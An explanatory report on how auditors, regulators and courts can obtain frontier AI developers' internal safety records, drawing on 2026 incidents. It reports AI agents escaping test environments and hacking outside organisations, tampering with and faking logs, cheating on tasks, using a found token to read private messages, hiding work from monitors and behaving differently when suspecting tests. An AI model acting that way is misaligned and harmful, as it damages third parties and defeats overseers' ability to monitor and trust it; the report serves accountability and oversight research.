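# Limits on what outside auditors, regulators and courts may see of frontier AI developers' internal safety records

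## Who can ask to see a developer's internal safety records

Internal safety records are unpublished documents, logs and data relevant to the risks of a company's AI models and how the company manages those risks. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers define these developers by numerical thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, puts its heaviest duties on a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

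Outsiders can see a frontier developer's internal safety records only if a contract, a statute or a court gives them the right to, and that right is always limited. It may cover only certain subjects, or only material the outsider can show a need for, and the outsider may have to keep the contents confidential.

### Records, reports and models

An AI agent is a model that works on its own for a stretch of time, running commands and using websites. Its activity log lists each step it took and when. Staff write an incident report after something goes wrong, describing what happened, who noticed, and what seems to have caused it. A release memo records the decision to release a model, ideally with the test results the managers had at the time and any objections from colleagues.

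Developers already publish some safety information, mostly in documents that accompany a new model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or audit models, and so have a stake in wider access. The reports that developers must send to governments do not fill this gap either. The Illinois Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the report need only contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description written by the developer. The log and the internal incident report stay in the company unless somebody has the power to demand them.

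Access to records is also separate from access to a model. Model access lets a person give the system tasks and watch what it does, while records show what the company itself found, and when. In the AI Act, the European Union's general statute on artificial intelligence, Article 91 covers documents and information, and Article 92 covers testing. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, set out its testing powers in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It may ask for access to the model's source code, its weights (the trained numbers that determine its output) and the infrastructure that hosts it, at any level of access that the company's employees have. It may also require the company to switch off logging that would track the Commission's tests.

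A tester who has a model's weights can measure how well it writes malicious code today, but can't learn from them whether staff measured the same thing in March and released the model anyway. The release memo could show this, but it may rest on a badly designed test, and a reader may need to run a better one to find out.

### Evaluators, auditors, regulators and litigants

Suppose a new model may be good at breaking into computer networks. An evaluator, an outsider who tests capabilities or behaviour, would give the model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An auditor would check the developer against a standard. If the developer has publicly promised to test for hacking ability before each release, the auditor would look for the dated results and for signs that somebody acted on them. A regulator, a public body that enforces a law, would check whether the developer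 broke that law. A litigant, a party to a lawsuit, might be a company whose network the model had damaged. It would look for evidence of what the developer knew beforehand.

These jobs overlap in practice. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Their proposed frontier AI audit includes both, so an auditor may run tests or rely on an evaluator's tests. Unlike an evaluator, who can report just a number, an auditor has to conclude whether the developer met the standard.

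Public officials can also become litigants. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general, their states' chief legal officers, sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An attorney general can use the office's investigative powers to seek a company's records, and after suing can also request documents as a litigant, under the court's rules and a judge's supervision.

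### Four routes to the records

Outsiders usually gain access to a developer's internal safety records by agreement, which is also the oldest route. The developer signs a contract with an evaluator or auditor and shares whatever the contract covers. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke, with terms the public rarely sees, and say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Because the developer decides what to share, outsiders who want more access later have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

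A legislature can instead order developers to undergo audits. According to the law firm Cooley, Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. Cooley notes that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of the largest online platforms.

Regulators can request safety records directly from developers. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91* of the AI Act, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider (the Act's term for a developer) must then supply the information. In the United States, an agency or a state attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to produce documents or answers before any lawsuit exists.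 The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

A subpoena is a formal command to hand over documents or testify, backed by legal penalties. Agencies and state attorneys general can issue one during an investigation, and lawyers in a lawsuit can use one to get documents from a company that is not a party to the case. If the recipient objects, a judge has to decide.

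A production order is a judge's decision that specified documents or data must be handed over in a lawsuit. In American civil cases, the parties first ask each other for documents, and the judge steps in when they cannot agree. The judge mainly considers relevance, which is whether a record bears on the question in dispute, and proportionality, which is whether the record's likely value justifies the cost, delay and intrusion of producing it. This route requires a lawsuit, so a member of the public who is merely worried about a model cannot use it.

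### What a developer can hold back

A developer that receives a valid demand may still have grounds to withhold some material from some readers. Privilege is a legal right to withhold certain communications, chiefly those with lawyers, even when they are relevant. If an engineer asks the company's lawyer whether the law requires the company to report an incident involving an AI agent, that message is probably privileged. The agent's activity log from the incident is not privileged, even if the engineer forwards it to the lawyer.

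A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The details of a training method can qualify. Trade secrecy usually protects records less than privilege does, because a court often makes the company produce the material and then limits who may read it. A protective order might allow only the other side's outside lawyers and a few named experts to read a document, and only for use in the case. The Commission's regulation of July 2026 sets similar limits. When a provider faces a possible fine, a small number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the Commission's whole file without deletions, including papers from other companies, but they may not pass the contents on to the provider.

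Developers keep some information secret for safety as well as commercial reasons. Brundage and colleagues note that developers withhold details of how a model might help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon, because those details could help a malicious reader do so. The log of a successful break-in may pose the same risk if it contains a working method of attack.

Redaction is the usual compromise, and it matters a good deal who does the redacting. Under the Illinois Act, the developer redacts the auditor's report, within statutory limits, and state authorities receive the redacted version. Brundage and colleagues would in some cases give regulators the full report and the public a summary or redacted version.

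The table compares the routes. The statutory audit entries describe Illinois, and the production order entries describe American civil courts. "Contempt" is the offence of disobeying a court.

| Route | Source of the power | Who fixes the scope | Who settles disputes | What refusal costs | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A contract | The two sides, often with the developer in the stronger position | The two sides, or a court or arbitrator under the contract | Whatever the contract provides, and perhaps some reputation | The outsider; the public sees what the contract allows |
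| Statutory audit | A duty that the statute lays on the developer | The statute: material "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The Act names nobody to rule on a disputed document; the attorney general can sue the developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, if the refusal amounts to failing to have the required audit | The auditor sees unredacted material; the state and the public get a redacted report |
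| Regulator's demand | A statute that empowers the agency | The agency, within the statute's test; in the EU, information "necessary" for assessing compliance | EU: the Commission decides on a fine after hearing the provider, and the Court of Justice can review it. US: a court, if the recipient resists | EU: a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. US: a court order, then penalties for disobeying it | The agency; wider disclosure is subject to confidentiality rules |
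| Production order | A court's authority over a lawsuit | The parties propose, and the judge sets limits | The judge, then a higher court | Money sanctions, contempt, or a ruling against the developer on the disputed point | The opposing side, sometimes only its lawyers and experts; the public, if the material comes out in open court |

The European amounts come from the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, which applies them to intentional or negligent failures. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, 3% is $600 million, several hundred times the Illinois maximum for a first violation. The European amounts are also maximums, and the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

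Material that one outside party obtains can also reach another. Cooley warns its clients that an audit's findings may become evidence in a regulator's investigation or a lawsuit, and may show regulators where to look. A developer that knows this has a reason to be careful about what it writes down for an auditor, even one it trusts.

### Why a hired auditor cannot compel anything

The power to force a company to open its files belongs to the state. Legislatures give some of this power to agencies, and courts hold it over the parties to a lawsuit and, through subpoenas, over others who have evidence. An audit firm is a private business, so if a developer refuses to show it a file, the firm cannot fine the developer or seize the file. It can argue, record the refusal or resign.

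If a developer promised an audit firm access to records in a contract and then refused it, the firm can sue for breach. But a lawsuit is poorly suited to the problem, because the firm may lose almost no money from one missing memo, the case could easily outlast the audit, and the firm would be suing its client.

A statute can do better by imposing a duty on the developer, as Illinois has done, but the auditor cannot enforce that duty. Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties, and the Act gives private persons no right to sue over a violation. An auditor who is refused access can alert the attorney general, who may not act. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although the Act forbids payment that depends on the results and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. The auditor does have some leverage, because the lead auditor must certify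 the results and a developer that needs a signed report cannot simply ignore the person who signs it.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Like the Illinois auditor, these experts are private persons, but a provider that shuts them out has refused the Commission and risks a fine under Article 101. The experts' role covers testing models under Article 92, while the Commission itself requests documents under Article 91.

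### Why the question became practical in 2026

In mid-July 2026, an autonomous agent built on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models under test had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Much of the evidence about what the agents had done, and why the test environments had failed to contain them, was in the developers' own records. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first requests for information that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for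 technology, later said that the requests about safety had gone to about ten companies and confirmed that the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. In the autumn, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Delaware's Department of Justice had also served a subpoena by early November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Illinois enacted its audit law in the same year, but no auditor has used it yet because developers do not have to hire one until 1 January 2028.

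## What the records contain and how they differ from ordinary company files

The records that bear on an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face range from board minutes to a copy of the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts such records into four classes. An internal audit function is a team inside a company that checks the company and reports to its board, but the classes come from earlier work on outside reviews and suit an outsider's request equally well.

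### Four classes of record

Structural information describes how a company intends to govern safety, and includes organisation charts, policies and board minutes. Procedural information describes how staff and systems should carry out those policies, and includes internal reports, system documentation and test methods. Operational information shows what people actually do, and includes incident records, interviews and working messages. Technical information comes from the systems themselves, and includes evaluation results, system logs, security settings and model weights.

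Technical information is the most sensitive class and structural information the least. But a reader who sees only the less sensitive classes learns mainly what the company intended to do. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers exploited them in a major data breach in 2017.

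The table sorts the main internal safety records into the classes, and some fall into two. It lists risk assessments as procedural because that class includes internal reports.

| Record | Class | Who makes it, and why | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Technical | Testing staff or hired evaluators, to measure a model before a decision | What could this version do under these test conditions? |
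| Agent transcripts | Technical | Software, automatically, so that staff can grade, debug or supervise the agent | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Written reasoning | Technical | The model, while it works on a task | What did the model put into words before it acted? |
| Monitoring alerts | Technical | Usually another model, to warn staff of bad behaviour | What did the company's systems notice, and when? |
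| Incident reports | Operational | Staff, to explain a failure and prevent another | What does the company think happened, and what did it change? |
| Risk assessments and drafts | Procedural | Safety staff and managers, to judge whether a risk is acceptable | Which risks did the company recognise, and did its view change? |
| Release decisions and staff messages | Structural (minutes) and operational (messages) | Managers and staff, to make the decision or object to it | Who knew what before the release? |
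| Security documents | Procedural (designs) and technical (settings) | Security staff, to protect models and networks | Which protections existed, and were they switched on? |
| Saved model versions | Technical | Training software, so that staff can resume, compare or deploy the model | What does this version do when somebody tests it again? |

### What staff and software write down

An evaluation score depends on testing and scoring choices that can't be recovered from the score alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, reports that Astra scored 55.78% on 322 questions about virology experiments. When OpenAI counted the questions Astra refused to answer as correct, to estimate the most the model might be able to do, the score rose to 63.11%. Both figures are well above the 31% that OpenAI uses as its warning level, but a model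 closer to that level could fall on either side of it depending on the method. OpenAI also revised the card's results on HealthBench, a medical test, nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the original runs. An outsider who wants to check a score therefore also needs the prompts, the scoring rules and the model's answers.

An agent's transcript is its activity log together with the messages it read and the output of the tools it used. It is the best record of what the agent did, but it may not show what caused an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of cause: problems in the system, such as dangerous training data; problems in the context, such as a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads; and cognitive failures, such as misunderstanding the user's request. To tell them apart, an investigator needs documentation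 of the system and information about the agent's tools in addition to the log.

Monitoring alerts record behaviour that the company's own systems flagged. OpenAI's monitor grades an agent's behaviour from 0 to 4, and level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 past tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The monitor flagged 13.62% of them at level 1 or 2 and 34 at level 3, so anyone who demanded every alert would have to find the 34 serious ones among about 7,400 minor ones.

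An alert does not show whether anybody acted on it. OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before the models reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites the company's technical report. To tell a missed warning from an ignored one, an investigator would need to know who opened each alert and what they wrote to colleagues afterwards.

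Incident reports put these pieces together, but they also include the company's own judgements. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, for example, concludes that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. An outsider could test that conclusion by running the safeguards on the agents' transcripts, but not from the report alone.

Drafts of a risk assessment can show whether a finding grew weaker between the testers' version and the one that managers approved. The cause may be pressure or a reviewer correcting a mistake, and comments on the draft may show which. For release decisions, Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors read unredacted board minutes to see whether the company ever deployed a model despite documented, unresolved safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues add approval emails, request tickets and the threads in which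 staff raise concerns with their managers. Of the internal safety records, those on release decisions most resemble ordinary company files.

### Why a model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or working text, before they answer or act. When an agent breaks into a network, this text can look like a confession, and it has real value as evidence. In OpenAI's tests, a second model was much better at judging what Astra had done when it read Astra's chain of thought than when it saw only Astra's actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises. In a group of runs likely to provoke misconduct, Astra always considered the limits of the assignment in its reasoning, and often went on to attack targets outside them. Reasoning of this kind is good evidence that the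 model had taken the limits into account.

The absence of such a passage means much less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. This is mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. It can also do more without writing. AISI estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes about half the time, compared with under four minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

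The reason stated in a model's chain of thought is sometimes wrong or incomplete. To detect this, OpenAI adds a piece of information to a question and checks whether the model's answers change, and then whether a reader of the chain of thought could tell that the addition made the difference. In one set of health questions, the addition shifted the pattern of Astra's answers, but the chain of thought offered a rationale that seemed independent of it. An investigator who read only the chain of thought would have drawn the wrong conclusion about why Astra gave those answers.

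Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI told models how to write their chain of thought, for example by avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When asked a history question and told to think about anything else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. When OpenAI told Astra to hide forbidden work from its monitors, it sometimes succeeded, mostly on tasks that needed little written reasoning.

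Even a frank statement in a model's reasoning can be hard to interpret. A claim that a target is simulated, for example, could be a sincere belief or a convenient excuse. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether AISI's exercises were simulations, which they were. If it attacked only because it believed the targets were fake, the tests are weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But AISI noted that in actual security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before taking forbidden actions.

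An outsider who asks for "the model's reasoning" may receive only a summary, which developers often show users in place of the raw chain of thought. In AISI's long hacking simulations, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. AISI could generally follow the raw text, although it was compressed and contained some phrases with no clear meaning. Requests should therefore specify the raw version.

OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents, according to Gizmodo. The Astra findings support both descriptions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and Astra was easier than Sol to judge from its actions alone. But these findings come mainly from OpenAI's tests of its own model, and the company concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. It is safest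 to treat a reasoning passage as a lead to check against the commands that followed it.

### A saved model can be tested again

An investigator can come close to rerunning a saved model's past decisions, which is not possible with an employee who is asked why she approved a release. The investigator can give the same version of the model the same task many times, changing one detail at a time to see what triggers a behaviour. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different points in its training, and comparing them can show when the behaviour first appeared.

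OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Outsiders could not examine that model by buying a subscription and would need OpenAI's help. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator that studied the incident, wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour. METR also wants them to see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar events.

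OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks, choosing ones whose conversations and files it could still restore. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn and had Astra write a new final turn, while another model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. The replays were fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the genuine ending from a pair, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, against 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. A replayed model may behave better because it suspects it is being watched.

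The investigator also needs the right version of the model. One product name can cover several versions, and OpenAI warns in its system card that the scores for older models may come from later versions than those first released. Gomez and colleagues propose a cryptographic check that the model a company tested is the one it deployed. Such a check compares short codes computed from the two model files, and any change to the weights would produce a different code.

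Deleting a saved model therefore destroys evidence that no document can replace, including answers to questions nobody has thought to ask yet. A developer may have honest reasons to delete one, such as storage costs or the risk of theft. OpenAI has dealt with the theft risk for Astra by encrypting its checkpoints and restricting access to them. Without the conversations, files and tool settings, an investigator can still question the model but cannot recreate the incident.

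### Other differences from ledgers and email

Ordinary company files include accounting ledgers, which list transactions compactly in a familiar format, and emails, which people write one at a time. AI agents produce records much faster than people can. About 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board in the Hugging Face incident within a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Nobody can read everything that so many agents write, so investigators must take samples or have other models search the text, and those models make mistakes. OpenAI's monitor has never raised a genuine level 4 alert, its most serious kind, outside artificial tests.

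Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs. A dishonest bookkeeper can falsify a ledger too, but an agent may have access to the system that records its actions. A log is stronger evidence if the developer keeps a copy that the agent cannot reach.

Some of the contents, such as weapons advice or a working attack, are dangerous to copy. Transcripts can also contain passwords and other people's data. In one replay, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. Documents on security controls can help an attacker get around them. Model weights are a special case because, unlike an email, they give whoever copies them the working model and not just information.

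Test questions need to stay secret for a different reason. OpenAI has a set of 60 unpublished questions on making biological weapons. If the questions leaked, later models might learn the answers in training, and a high score would no longer show real ability.

Many of the records also contain users' private conversations. OpenAI bases some of its safety tests on difficult exchanges from real use, including conversations about self-harm, and a log of suspected misuse may include what the user typed. Company email also contains personal information, but the users in these records usually have no connection with the company beyond using its product. Courts have already faced this problem in disputes over chat logs.

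Finally, accounting standards define what a ledger entry means, and the law commonly requires companies to keep their accounts for a set number of years. Few agreed rules of either kind exist for agent transcripts and monitoring alerts. Definitions change even within one company. OpenAI recently increased the number of misbehaviour categories its monitor tracks from 6 to 11, which makes comparisons with earlier counts harder. Gomez and colleagues describe an invented audit in which routine deletion had removed key conversations before anybody investigated, and they suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days.

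### Where the differences call for wider, narrower or more secure access

Access needs to be wider wherever a document alone cannot settle the question. Because a chain of thought is uncertain evidence, someone investigating an agent's motive also needs to see its actions, its tools and, ideally, the saved model. The relevant period may also be longer than the incident. OpenAI defined the Hugging Face incident as running from 7 to 13 July, but CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that, by OpenAI's own account, the underlying behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. A request limited to that week in July would have missed the beginning of that behaviour. Where a developer deletes records on a short schedule, preserving them is more urgent than settling who may read them.

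Private conversations are the clearest case for narrower access. An auditor who wants to know whether staff answered alerts on time rarely needs to know what the users said, and the developer can remove names or supply only the relevant exchanges. The volume of agent records is another reason to supply only a selection. But if the developer selects only what its monitor flagged, the auditor will never see what the monitor missed, so the auditor needs some say in which records are included.

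Dangerous content in a record sometimes justifies withholding part of it and sometimes justifies only tighter security. A reader checking whether a biology test took place before a release needs only the date and the score, so the developer can leave out the model's answers. But the answers are necessary for judging whether the test was any good, and in that case the developer can reduce the risk of a leak by controlling how the reader works. Gomez and colleagues describe a "clean room", in which the reader uses a computer that has no outside connection and cannot export files, while the developer logs everything the reader does.

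Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) argue in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that outside evaluators should likewise have access only to what their work requires, and only until that work ends. Google supported their project. They list seven security risks of outside access, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen login details. Many of these risks depend on the kind of access. For example, an evaluator can query a saved model on the developer's own computers without holding a copy of its weights. If a developer cannot safely allow even controlled access to technical records, Gomez and colleagues would have the auditor offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusions.

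## Access that developers grant by agreement

Contracts for voluntary access are seldom public, but in 2026 several evaluators described the main terms of their agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, including what each company could withhold or redact.

### From invitation to publication

Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, describes one such contract in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026).

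OpenAI and Transluce first agreed that Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's post-training tests detect whether a model deceives people, manipulates them or cheats to get a good score. This choice of question determines which records Transluce has reason to see. The minutes of a release meeting, for example, have little to do with the quality of a test.

Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest and for security or confidentiality problems. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space.

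The team has six weeks of access, starting in early December. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. It can also read selected tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI's documents arguing that its systems are safe. The team can request further access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse.

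Disagreements go first to the team's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. It describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance.

OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest. It can say publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. The board committee receives the complete findings.

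The contract also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. OpenAI has attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to one such model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, the board committee would learn of it, but the public might not.

### What OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators

The investigation of that attack is the best-documented case of access by agreement. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine what its agents had done. The three, who took no payment, were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

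The agreement listed seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer could shift some blame from the models to the test, but the question was reasonable. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

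The two sides agreed to leave out everything else, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier called for independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR acknowledged then that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The narrower investigation produced a public report by 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, but left open the questions that matter most for preventing another.

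The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in this material in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought. OpenAI also handed over 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth.

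The investigators had both the messages and the transcripts, so they could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. With the transcripts alone, they would have had to take OpenAI's word that the set was nearly complete. The check was still limited because both sets of records came from OpenAI.

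OpenAI did not let the investigators question the internal model that had carried out most of the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not search it themselves. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. They did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before it came out.

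The investigators also relied on OpenAI to help them read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators searched them with agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They caught the agents making mistakes and could not rule out that the agents had lied, but said they could not have done the work in the time available without them.

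The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from what they published. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they point out in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

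The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and they write that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but checking the published report against the facts will not reveal where this concern softened the wording.

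Even with these limits, the investigators learned things from the records that outside evidence could not show. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems, but not why. The agents' reasoning indicated that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored, and that they joined the attack while recognising it as unethical and outside their task. The investigators also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained false entries that agents had created by making one command look like another. The cases they found were small and obvious experiments. Any regulator or court that later obtains the transcripts will need to know about these entries before treating the transcripts as an exact account.

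### How much confidence a review can support

Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for such differences in January 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, measure how much a reader of an audit must take on trust. They run from time-limited audits of a particular system to continuous checking that a dishonest company could not defeat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and describe it as the peak of current practice. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about one system.

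At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. They might examine how the company makes release decisions as well as how a particular model behaves. They still cannot rule out a determined effort to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues propose this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to assume even less and to examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. Only an AAL-4 audit can rule out deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level technically or organisationally feasible yet. An AAL-4 auditor would need a way to establish that a developer had no hidden logs or undisclosed models, which is much harder than checking the logs and models the developer hands over.

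The Hugging Face investigation is closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2, though it does not match either level exactly. It used raw transcripts, the kind of non-public evidence that AAL-2 calls for, but it covered a single incident and excluded most of the company's own conduct. The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had deliberately left gaps in the transcripts, but they relied on OpenAI's statement for assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

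Brundage and colleagues want access in proportion to the scope of an audit and the level of assurance it aims for. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert would limit each evaluator's access to what the work requires, because of the damage a leak could do. The two principles agree in easy cases but differ when an auditor is looking for problems that nobody has identified, because it is then hard to say in advance which records the work requires. Company-wide audits at AAL-2 often have this difficulty.

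### When the conclusions are public and the evidence is not

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how extensive redaction can be. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup.

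METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely. It also had the right to disclose the redactions and to tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

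Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is plausible, but it would justify withholding almost exactly the same material as the first. An outsider who cannot see the evidence therefore cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

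These redactions also matter more because the evidence was unclear. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read the same data differently, but only METR and Anthropic can see it.

Disagreements have still become public despite redaction. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, and it gave METR a private version of the August 2026 edition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about the February edition, because it did not think the report adequately supported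 its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or undermine the people who control them, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo points out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using earlier versions internally for a long time. Testing the final version also cannot show whether the company's monitors cover all its uses. Apollo argues that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, and that testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour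 behind the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators. Soon after, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

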